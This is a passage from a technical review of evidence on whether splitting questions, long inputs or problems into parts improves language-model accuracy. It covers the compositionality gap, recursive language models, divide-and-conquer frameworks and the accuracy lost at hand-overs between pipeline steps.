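The compositionality gap, g, sets an upper limit on what splitting a question into hops can add. Let h be the share of questions for which a model gets every hop right when asked separately. A single call gets h × (1 − g) of the questions right by combining the separate facts. It also gets a further share, r, right even though the model gets at least one hop wrong when asked separately. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives an example of how this can happen. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" because Johansson and the United States often appear together in its training data.

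Perfect splitting means asking the right subquestions and passing on every answer intact. If one wrong hop always spoils the final answer, such a system gets exactly h of the questions right. Its gain is therefore

h − [h × (1 − g) + r] = h × g − r

which is at most h × g. A model that knows few facts has little to gain because h is low, and a model that combines its facts well has little to gain because g is low. The table below takes the gaps from Khandelwal and Pavlick, but the values of h are made up for illustration.

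| | All hops known, h (assumed) | Gap, g (measured) | Most that splitting can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 15% | 72% | 11 points |
| Llama 3 405B | 80% | 39% | 31 points |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 42 points |
| o4-mini | 90% | 18% | 16 points |

With these values, the limit rises as models learn more facts and falls when written reasoning closes much of the gap, g. The limit shrinks only if g falls proportionally faster than h rises. In the GPT-3 family g didn't fall, so larger models had more to gain from splitting questions. If g stays at 40%, for instance, raising h from 20% to 80% lifts the limit from 8 points to 32. But h can't exceed 100%, so once a model knows nearly all the facts, any further drop in g lowers the limit.

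*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports real counts that show the rising part of this curve. It sorted questions with two to four hops by whether a model got the parts and the whole right. The older GPT-J-6B failed on 842 questions although it knew every hop, and the stronger Llama 3 8B failed on 1,294. Llama failed on a smaller share of the questions whose hops it knew, 52% against 67%. But it knew all the hops for about 73% of the questions, against about 43% for GPT-J, so splitting could have helped on about 50% more questions. (The 73% and 43% are somewhat too high, because the counts leave out questions that a model got right despite missing a hop.) Among four-hop questions, failures despite knowing every hop more than doubled, from 178 to 397.

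The limit of h × g applies only if the solvers answer the hops as accurately as they did in the test that measured h. If each solver also writes out its reasoning, it may get more hops right, and the decomposed system can then gain more than this limit.

### Four-hop questions with models from 2026

The questions in *Omanic* let us compare splitting questions with written reasoning on much stronger models. One example is which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The model has to find George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then the number 35, then Fine Gael. There are 967 such questions, each with four answer options, so guessing would get 25% right.

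Gu and colleagues also gave the models the four subquestions one by one, with the earlier answers filled in. Those answers seem to have been the models' own, since the average error on the last subquestion (33.1%) almost equals the rate they report for chains that carry mistakes forward (33.0%). If so, accuracy on the last subquestion is the accuracy of a system that splits questions perfectly and has the model answer each part.

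| | Whole question, direct | Whole question, chain-of-thought | Subquestions, direct | Subquestions, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 68.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 78.4% |

When the three models answered directly, splitting questions into subquestions added 13 to 21 points. Models with lower baselines gained more, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Reasoning through the whole question in one context beat answering the subquestions directly by about 5 to 6 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning for both whole questions and subquestions, splitting still added 6 to 9 points.

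This remaining gain probably overstates the benefit of splitting. The models didn't have to find the subquestions themselves, and each subquestion came with four options, so the correct intermediate answer was always listed. Four calls also allow more reasoning than one. Still, the gain is evidence against the strongest version of the fading hypothesis, because these models could reason through the whole question but did better when given its parts.

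Gu and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many hops a model missed when asked separately. When it missed none, direct answers to the whole question averaged only about 60% accuracy, and chain-of-thought added 21.9 points. When it missed three of the four hops, chain-of-thought did not help (−0.7 points). Like splitting a question, writing out steps therefore seems to help a model use facts it already knows, but not to supply missing ones.

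### Why models fail to combine facts they know

Without written steps, a model has to make both lookups in a single pass through its layers. The earlier layers identify the bridge, and the later ones use it to find the second fact. If the bridge appears too late, or in a form the later layers can't use, the second lookup fails. Writing the bridge down solves this problem by making it part of the input, so the model can start the second lookup at the first layer. Passing the bridge to a separate call has the same effect.

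Making models larger seems to help mainly with the first lookup. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined how LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters process phrases such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". In larger models, the description of the singer more often strengthened the internal signal for Stevie Wonder. But strengthening that signal didn't make larger models any more likely to use their stored information about his mother. If this holds more widely, increasing model size raises h faster than it lowers g, and the room for splitting increases.

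Small models from the last two years are still much better at recalling individual facts than at combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly, depending on the model and the wording. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

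The gap is wider for facts that a model has only recently learned. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) taught three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked them who the head of state of that person's country was. The models could combine two facts from their original training 51% to 55% of the time, but only about 30% of the time when the first fact was newly taught. Yet they could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. Multiplying these rates suggests that asking two separate questions would have given the right answer about 83% to 91% of the time, a gain of more than 50 points. A company that has trained a model on its own recent records therefore has a practical reason to split questions, at least if the model answers without reasoning.

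Shi traced the failure to how ordinary training stores a new fact. The model learns to output "Japan", but in the middle layers, where the second lookup happens, its internal state still resembles the one for the old country. A training method that corrected this state raised accuracy on the combined questions to 62–71%, without any multi-hop examples. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) had found a related weakness in a stronger model. After GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B were trained on invented facts, neither could combine two of them without writing out steps, although they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

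Experiments with small networks suggest that better training could close the gap altogether. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The networks learned to combine facts, but failed whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training. Running the data through the same layers twice largely fixed this, because those layers could then perform both lookups. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) got a similar network to combine such facts without changing its design, by presenting every fact a second time in the position where a second hop would normally appear. They tested this only on a small network and artificial data, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that their fix also works with modern architectures and real-world text. Both results suggest that g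 depends on more than size, and that a developer could lower it without making the model write out intermediate steps.

Models can also fail to combine facts when all the information is in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of text and tested them before any further training. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the 8B transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of this advantage over guessing. The result shows that the models learned little of this skill from ordinary text, though later training and written steps would probably make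 such a question easy.

### When putting the parts together is the hard step

In a multi-hop question, the answer to the last hop is the final answer, so once the question is split correctly, there is almost nothing left to combine. In many other tasks, combining the intermediate answers takes more work. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) broke hard mathematics problems into intermediate results, or milestones, and tested whether models could solve these separately. For every model tested, the most common failure was to solve all the milestones but not the original problem, which happened on 33% to 48% of the problems. In these cases, the model still failed when the researchers gave it a roadmap of the solution and the answers to the milestones.

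Even a perfect splitter and perfect solvers would therefore not have helped much with those problems. The roadmap alone was enough for 7% to 12% of the problems, and another 2% to 7% needed the milestone answers as well. For mathematics of this kind, the h × g limit can be far above what splitting achieves, because a high g may mean that the model can't combine the results. A stronger model might then gain more from splitting than a weaker one, since it would be better at using the solvers' answers.

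### Learning to do without the split

Training on a particular task can also make a model strong enough that splitting the task no longer helps. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, tested models that answer questions about a passage in the prompt. They used subquestions written by people, which were about as good as subquestions could be. A model with no training on the task did better with subquestions than without them. Models trained to answer the whole question at once surpassed that model's performance with subquestions after 100 to 250 training examples in one case and 250 to 1,000 in another.

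With the full training set, splitting questions could lower accuracy. Alpaca-7B exactly matched the expected answer on 59.9% of questions when it answered them whole, and on 54.8% when it answered the subquestions one at a time. LLaMA-7B scored 59.8% and 53.4%. Some less strict methods, such as showing the model all the subquestions and its earlier answers at every step, did about as well as no splitting, but none was reliably better. The models are obsolete, but the design is useful because it varies the amount of training while keeping the task the same.

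Wei and colleagues examined 50 errors the untrained model made with subquestions and found that 40% came from a wrong answer carried forward from an earlier step. Another 42% were mostly scoring problems, in which the model gave a valid answer that was not on the list of accepted answers. When the models trained on subquestions, the learning signal reached only the last step, so they couldn't learn to give better intermediate answers. The harm at full training may therefore reflect this training method more than splitting questions in general.

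The models that answered whole questions in this study learned only from final answers, and people had supplied the correct ones. Iterated amplification also relies on learning from final answers, but the decomposed system supplies them.

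## Evidence from inputs too long to read well in one pass

Splitting a long input can help even when the reasoning is easy, because each model call has less to read. Twenty supplier contracts, for example, can run to hundreds of pages. Multi-hop questions don't pose this difficulty because they are only a sentence or two long.

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-5's is 272,000 tokens, about as much text as two novels. Anything longer has to be shortened, searched or split. But accuracy usually starts to fall well before the window is full, a problem researchers call context rot, so splitting might also help with inputs that fit.

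### Why accuracy falls with length

How fast accuracy falls as the input grows depends on how much of the input matters for the answer. *Recursive Language Models* compares three kinds of task. The easiest is finding one phrase in unrelated text, which strong models do reliably even with a million tokens. In OOLONG, the input is a long list of questions. The model has to sort them into categories, such as "entity" or "abbreviation", and then answer a query about the totals, so doubling the list doubles the work. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to list all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and doubling the entries makes about four times as many pairs. In a single call, GPT-5 scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG lists of 131,000 tokens, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs lists of only 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of its context window.

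Some of this decline occurs because a longer list offers more chances for a mistake. Splitting the list can't change this unless the solvers are more accurate per line than a single call. They might be, for several reasons. Li and colleagues found that models reason less about each task when a prompt contains many of them. Irrelevant text may also distract a model. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a long, cluttered prompt is unlike what the model saw in training, even if each part would be familiar on its own.

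Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested the effect of distraction by removing irrelevant text. He used 240 questions from BABILong, which asks where people and objects are, based on a few simple facts scattered through pages from old books. He cut each text to a quarter of its length, once by removing only book passages and once by deleting the middle regardless of what it contained.

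| Model | Full text | Quarter left, facts kept | Quarter left, middle deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Careful trimming raised accuracy by 8 and 10 points for the two weaker models but by less than 2 points for the two stronger ones, and the smaller gains could be chance. The fading hypothesis predicts this pattern. Arjmandi says the stronger models were at their ceiling, which is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.7, which still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On two harder question types with 32,000 tokens of text, Opus scored 40% and 50% with the full text and slightly less after trimming, so something other than the removed text was limiting its accuracy.

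Deleting the middle of the text removed at least one fact in over 99% of cases, and it hurt the strongest model most. A splitter that gives a strong model the wrong part of a text can therefore lower the model's performance far more than a good splitter could raise it.

All the text in an OOLONG list is relevant, so Arjmandi shortened the lists and scored three Claude models against the correct answers for the shorter lists. Their accuracy didn't measurably change. But the models had only 128 tokens for their answers, too few to work through even a short list line by line, so this may be only weak evidence against splitting.

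### When a weak system beats a strong single call

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses that splitting causes from those it avoids. In their system, a planner cuts the input into chunks and writes the instructions, workers read one chunk each, and a manager merges their reports. They ask what fraction of the ideal score remains at each stage.

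Suppose that perfect reports from the workers, combined in the best possible way, would earn 90% of the full score. The missing 10% is the task loss, which arises because some answers depend on several chunks at once. If the real manager, given the same perfect reports, earns only 95% of that, the difference is the aggregation loss. The workers' own mistakes cause the model loss. If they leave 80% of what remains, the system keeps 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 68% of the ideal score. Taking the negative logarithm of each fraction turns the product into a sum:

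total loss = task loss + aggregation loss + model loss

Xu and colleagues then prove that a chunked system of weak models will beat a single call to a strong model on long enough inputs if the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length and the chunked system's loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. The invented figures below use a loss of 0.01n² for the strong model and 0.05n for the weak system, where n is the number of chunks in the input.

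| Length in chunks | Strong model, single call | Weak models, one chunk each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% |
| 5 | 78% | 78% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 2% | 37% |

The weak system does better beyond five chunks. If a new strong model had a quarter of the loss at every length, the crossover would move to 20 chunks rather than disappear, as in the moving hypothesis.

However, the theorem's assumptions don't always hold. On a test with four answer options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so the loss can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.4, and can't keep growing as the proof requires. The manager also has to read one report per chunk, so with thousands of chunks its own input becomes long and its loss per chunk may start to rise too. Because the theorem compares two different models, and strong workers would presumably do even better than weak ones, it supports splitting long inputs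 but not using weak models.

The framework distinguishes three regimes. With sparse retrieval, such as finding one fact, all the losses are small and splitting makes little difference. When the task loss dominates, which Xu and colleagues call the "silo effect", better workers can't make up for this loss because the information they need is in another worker's chunk. When the model loss of a single call dominates ("brain fog"), splitting works best.

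Good instructions can sometimes reduce the task loss. One of the six tasks in the experiments was to find a particular number in a long list, such as the second smallest. If one chunk contains 3, 9 and 12 and another contains 5, 7 and 20, workers who each report the second smallest number return 9 and 7, and the manager can't recover the right answer, 5. The planner therefore instructed each worker to report the two smallest numbers in its chunk.

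In single calls, most of the models became much less accurate at looking up values once the input reached tens of thousands of tokens. On long inputs, weaker models working in chunks often outperformed a single call to GPT-4o, except when the answer depended heavily on connections between chunks. The GPT-4o version was from August 2024, and the other models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were from the same year, so the input lengths at which splitting helped them are long out of date. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models: GPT-5-mini with recursive calls outperformed a single call to GPT-5 on difficult long-input tests, at a lower cost per question.

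### How a recursive language model works

Equal chunks suit some tasks but not others. In a recursive language model, the model itself decides how to divide the input, by writing code:

1. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and adds a function that sends any piece of text to a fresh model call.
2. The main call, known as the root, learns how long the input is, how it begins and how to reach the rest. It doesn't receive the whole text.
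3. The root writes code. It might print a passage, search for a keyword, or run a loop that sends each contract to a separate call and stores the answers.
4. The session runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of what the code printed. Everything else stays in variables.
5. The root continues until it has put an answer into a designated variable, and the system returns that answer.

Many coding agents can also run programs and call other models, but they often load the input into their own context and write out each request to another model separately, which soon fills that context. A root model that writes a three-line loop can launch a thousand calls without reading a thousand requests or replies. It can also assemble an answer longer than any single call could write, which helps with the long lists in OOLONG-Pairs.

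The researchers varied how deeply calls could nest. At depth 0, the root model can handle the input with code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can also make ordinary model calls. At greater depths, those calls get their own Python sessions and can make further calls. Comparing depths 0 and 1 shows how much the model calls add beyond code alone.

### A larger gain for the stronger model

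The table gives the scores of GPT-5 and the weaker Qwen3-Coder on the two tasks that require nearly every line of the input. The GPT-5 system used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

| | Single call | Code only | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
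| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On OOLONG, both models scored 12 points higher with one level of sub-calls than with a single call. On OOLONG-Pairs, both scored 0.1 with a single call, and one level of sub-calls added 58 points for GPT-5 but only 23 for Qwen3-Coder. Deeper recursion then raised GPT-5's score to 76.0 but did not help Qwen3-Coder, whose coding errors spread to the sub-calls. The one exception was a search through 1,000 documents, where a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 44.7 to 68.0.

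These results contradict the claim that gains always fade as models grow stronger. When neither model could do the task in a single call, the stronger one gained more than twice as much from decomposition, as the growth hypothesis predicts. But the evidence comes from 20 questions and two models from different companies. The gain on lists this long would also shrink once a model could handle them in a single call, because of the ceiling effect.

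Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain on OOLONG-Pairs. The recursive system cost about twice as much per question as a single call to GPT-5 ($0.33 against $0.16), but spending the difference on more single calls and taking a vote wouldn't help when their answers score 0.1. On OOLONG, the recursive system cost three times as much as a single call, and the researchers didn't test whether a vote among several single calls would have done as well.

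The document search produced the largest gain for GPT-5, from 0 to 91.3, because the inputs had 6 to 11 million tokens and didn't fit into the model's context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it could keep the documents in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, where keyword searches are of little use, the same agent scored 4.8.

### Code or separate calls

GPT-5 achieved most of its gain on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 0, where it could not call any other model. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* that the recursive system's benefit generally comes mainly from handling the input with code, and that sub-calls add little. In their own runs of the system, sub-calls helped Qwen3-Coder on three tests but lowered GPT-5's score on two of them. They suggest that a model that already reads long inputs well may not need sub-calls, which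 is the fading hypothesis.

The original study's results look quite different. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when the root could make sub-calls, compared with using code alone.

| | GPT-5, original study | GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, original study | Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
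| Document search | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On the first two tests, the two studies found opposite effects for both models. The test on code has only 50 questions, so chance could account for much of the disagreement, and neither study is good evidence that the value of sub-calls on such tasks rises or falls with model strength. On OOLONG, sub-calls helped both models in both studies. A program can search a folder of code for a function name, but a model has to read each line to tell what kind of thing a question is about, and a fresh call with a short prompt does that well.

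Alizadeh and colleagues also let the system attempt each question eight times and choose an answer based on agreement between attempts, stated confidence and length of reasoning. This way, GPT-5 scored 74.1 on the code questions and 94.6 on the document search without any sub-calls, better than a single recursive attempt. The attempts ran in parallel, so they took little extra time, but they used much more computation. On OOLONG, sub-calls still added about 5 points when both versions had eight attempts (65.5 against 60.7).

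### Losses on shorter inputs

Alizadeh and colleagues tested a wider range of lengths and found that the recursive system often did worse than a single call on inputs below about 131,000 tokens. It did better with code and tables than with long documents and conversations, whose meaning is harder to extract with a program.

The original study reports a much lower threshold, with recursion outperforming GPT-5 on every input longer than about 16,000 tokens. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues used OOLONG lists from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 50 questions per length and about 650 in total, which suggests 13 lengths, each double the last. Five of the seven lengths below 131,000 tokens would then be about 16,000 or less, where the original study doesn't claim an advantage either. Their other test set contains many documents and conversations, and recursion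 was weak on these at any length.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried to reproduce the original results with two other open models, also using relatively short inputs (1,000 to 65,000 tokens for OOLONG). Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG in a single call, 60.0 with one level of recursion and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 in a single call, 42.1 with one level and 33.7 with two.

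Format errors distort the apparent result that recursion helped a model that couldn't do the task, DeepSeek, and harmed one that could, Kimi. According to an appendix, DeepSeek found the answers in its single calls but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its true gain from recursion is unknown and may be negative. Kimi's loss is more credible, but format errors contributed to it too, because the model sometimes returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself. Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so Kimi's drop of 26.6 points amounts to about five questions.

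In single calls, both models found a phrase hidden in unrelated text every time. With one level of recursion, accuracy fell to 85% for DeepSeek and 90% for Kimi, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. With two levels, DeepSeek averaged 344.5 seconds and was right 70% of the time. In one of these cases, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. This answer would be expected if the call received the question without the text, which would be an extreme hand-over loss.

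Immature software also causes some of the losses. In *π²* (2026), more than half of the recursive results were incomplete because the publicly available package overflowed the model's context. Such losses are weak evidence about splitting itself, and better software should prevent many of them. The extra hand-overs would remain, and splitting a short input that the model can already read well brings little benefit to offset them.

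### Short problems that need long reasoning

A problem can also overload a single context if its solution is long, even when the question is short. LongCoT-mini tests models on problems with many interdependent parts. *Recursive Language Models* evaluates GPT-5.2 on it in a single call, in a recursive system with one level of sub-calls, and in the same system with hints on how to split the problems.

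| | Single call | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive system scored 12 points higher than the single call overall, but the difference varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose by 56 points in chess but fell by 20 in mathematics and 29 in computer science. With hints, the recursive system outperformed the single call in every subject. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve the parts of many mathematics problems but often didn't divide them sensibly on its own, so its low score without hints was due more to poor splitting than to any fixed loss in accuracy from using separate calls.

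GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-5, and it still gained a good deal from the recursive system. But some of this gain may not come from splitting the task. The recursive system could use Python to search through chess moves or check logical conditions, while the single call had no Python session. The published comparison doesn't include a version with code but no sub-calls, so it can't separate the two effects. The gains in mathematics and computer science, about 6 points each, also depended on hints that the model didn't come up with.

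### Training models to split

The weakest models struggled as roots because they wrote poor code. Other models misused the tools. Qwen3-Coder, given the prompt written for GPT-5, made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning. Some models submitted their plan as the final answer.

A little training fixes much of this. The researchers had Qwen3-Coder solve 750 long-input tasks recursively, three times each. They discarded the failures, corrected common mistakes in how it used the system, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the remaining runs. They trained only the root's behaviour, reasoning that a sub-call is an ordinary request, which the model can already handle. Qwen3-8B's results on the four main tests, which were unrelated to the training tasks, improved by a median of 28% over its earlier scores, and it ran more than three times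 as fast. On three of the tests, it scored close to what GPT-5 scored in a single call. So a weak model may gain little from splitting tasks simply because it has never learned how, and training can teach it to do so without making it much stronger in other ways.

Splitting tasks may also help models learn rules that still work on longer problems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on nested calculations, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding 1. Some models saw the full record of the calculation at every step, as in chain-of-thought. Others saw only the current subproblem and the answers to any smaller subproblems they had delegated. With enough examples, the chain-of-thought models became as accurate as the others on problems like those in training. But when the records were only modestly longer than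 those in training, their accuracy collapsed, while the others stayed accurate.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a full record contains shortcuts. For example, an intermediate result might happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so the model learns to copy it. A model that never sees that result can't learn the shortcut. They prove that a chain-of-thought model of about the same size could follow the correct rule, so the problem is what the model learns, not what it can represent. The explanation should apply to large models as well as small ones. But the advantage comes from training with separate contexts, so a model trained in the ordinary way won't necessarily gain it when a developer splits its prompts.

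Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with language tasks. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In single calls, the model often scored higher during training than the recursive system, but much of its improvement didn't carry over to the longer inputs. The recursive system's scores on long inputs rose along with its training scores. The program the root learned to write for a short list usually worked for a long one too, and each sub-call still received a short piece of text.

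### Tests with models from late 2026

The same study, from November 2026, has the most recent comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, which is considerably stronger despite having slightly fewer parameters. They averaged scores over eight difficult benchmarks, most of them with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
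|---|---|---|
| Single call | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Code only | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Recursive | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive, trained on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

Without special training, recursion lowered the weaker model's average by 7 points and raised the stronger one's by 16. Compared with code alone, adding sub-calls made almost no difference to the weaker model but raised the stronger model's average by nearly 10 points. Half of the stronger model's gain from recursion came from one benchmark with about 456 million tokens of documents, too many for a single call to read. Without that benchmark, the stronger model still gains about 9 points and the weaker one still loses about 9.

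This is better evidence for the growth hypothesis than the comparison of GPT-5 with Qwen3-Coder. It covers more tasks, both models come from the same company, and each made its own sub-calls. Even so, two models aren't enough to establish a trend. The stronger model still did worse with recursion on two of the eight benchmarks, including the one with the shortest inputs, at about 31,000 tokens.

Training narrowed the difference between the models but didn't remove it. On the short tasks, the weaker model learned to make fewer sub-calls and rely more on code, while the stronger one learned to make more sub-calls. The best system, RLM-27B, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained on about 9,500 worked examples, and it averaged 58.5. After training, 97% of its runs used sub-calls, up from 43%, and it needed about a third as many turns. Its 28-point lead over the single call overstates the benefit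 of splitting because the single-call model had no comparable training. Claude Opus 5.5 had also designed the practice tasks around strategies that suit these benchmarks.

The study includes GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, as a reference point on the six tasks with short and long versions, but runs it only inside the recursive system. Its gain from decomposition is unknown because the study has no single-call score to compare against. Qwen3.8-27B is therefore the strongest recent model in these studies with scores for both methods, and it is far weaker than frontier models.

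In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues strung four tasks together so that the model had to solve each one, in at most two attempts, before it could see the next. They chose tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. At that rate it should have completed about 90% of the sequences, but it completed only 55.2% in one main context. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh recursive call after each success lowered this to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which solved the same tasks separately only 57.7% of the time, completed 19.3% of the sequences in one main context, 12.4% with the instruction and 9.9% after the same training. Fresh contexts helped only the model that could already solve the individual tasks reliably, and only after training.

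## Experiments that measure what is lost between steps

Splitting a task usually changes several things at once, including the number of calls, the amount of reasoning and what each call can see. Bu and colleagues changed only what each call could see. They tested 21 open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. They compared three set-ups:

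- **Single call:** the model reads the whole problem and answers with chain-of-thought.
- **Strict pipeline:** a fixed series of calls works on the problem, and each call after the first sees only the output of the call before it.
- **Restored pipeline:** the calls and their instructions stay the same, but every later call also sees the original problem.

The decomposition tax is the accuracy of the restored pipeline minus that of the strict one. The main pipeline has four calls. The first lists the quantities in the problem and what must be found, the second sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

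Restoring the problem raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.0% to 55.5%, still below the 79.5% it reached in a single call. The missing problem therefore accounted for 40.5 of the 64.5 points lost through splitting, and other causes accounted for the remaining 24.0. On these figures, each of the three hand-overs kept about 65% of what the next call needed, since 55.5% × 0.65³ is about 15%. The model's tax was the largest in the main tests, but 17 of 20 models had a clearly positive tax on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, restoring the problem typically recovered about 63% of the difference.

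The restored pipeline also reads more text, which might help for reasons unrelated to the content. To test this with three models on GSM-Hard, the researchers used a placebo that kept the problem's layout but blanked out every word, or every word but one. The placebo still supplied at least 60% of the extra tokens, yet accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing half of the words recovered almost none of the accuracy lost in the strict pipeline, and showing three quarters recovered only 15% to 40%. The missing content therefore explains the loss much better than the missing length does. The study didn't test whether the strict pipeline would catch up if it used the same number of tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt.

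### What a message has to keep

Suppose Ann has three times as many marbles as Ben and they have 24 together. A call that must list the quantities in this problem might pass on "3, 24, find Ben's marbles". Both numbers are correct, but the next call gets no information about what the 3 refers to.

Bu and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions by rewriting the instruction for one call in a three-call pipeline. The table shows the resulting tax, in points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

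| What the call must pass on | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus every relationship between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the output was a list, asking for the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. So much of the loss in the strict pipeline came from a badly worded instruction, which a developer can fix with almost no effort.

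When only one later call can be shown the original problem again, choosing a call after the loss works better than choosing one before it, even though later calls depend on the earlier one's output. All seven models tested showed this pattern on both benchmarks. In a pipeline whose second call passed on a stripped-down list, showing gemma-3-12B the problem again at every later call raised its score by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the third call raised the score by 23.5 points, while showing it only to the second call lowered it by 2.5. The second call still had to write the same kind of list, so the information was lost again before the third call could use it.

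Predicting which call needs the repair is harder. The researchers had a rule that did this from the wording of the prompts, but it failed on new pipelines. They recommend restoring the problem to one call at a time and measuring the result.

### What remains after the repair

The three newest models in the study also lost accuracy at their hand-overs. The table compares them with gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. For the newer models, the restored accuracy is the strict accuracy plus the reported tax.

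| | Single call | Strict pipeline | Restored pipeline | Tax | Gap left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 24.0 |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 3.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 5.5 |

A better model doesn't reliably lose less when it can't see the problem. The three newer models had an average tax of 23 points, compared with 34 for three older ones (gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). But a larger group of ten older models averaged 27 points, so the size of the drop depends on which older models are compared. And gemma-4-12B, which had the best single-call score of the three newer models, also had the highest tax.

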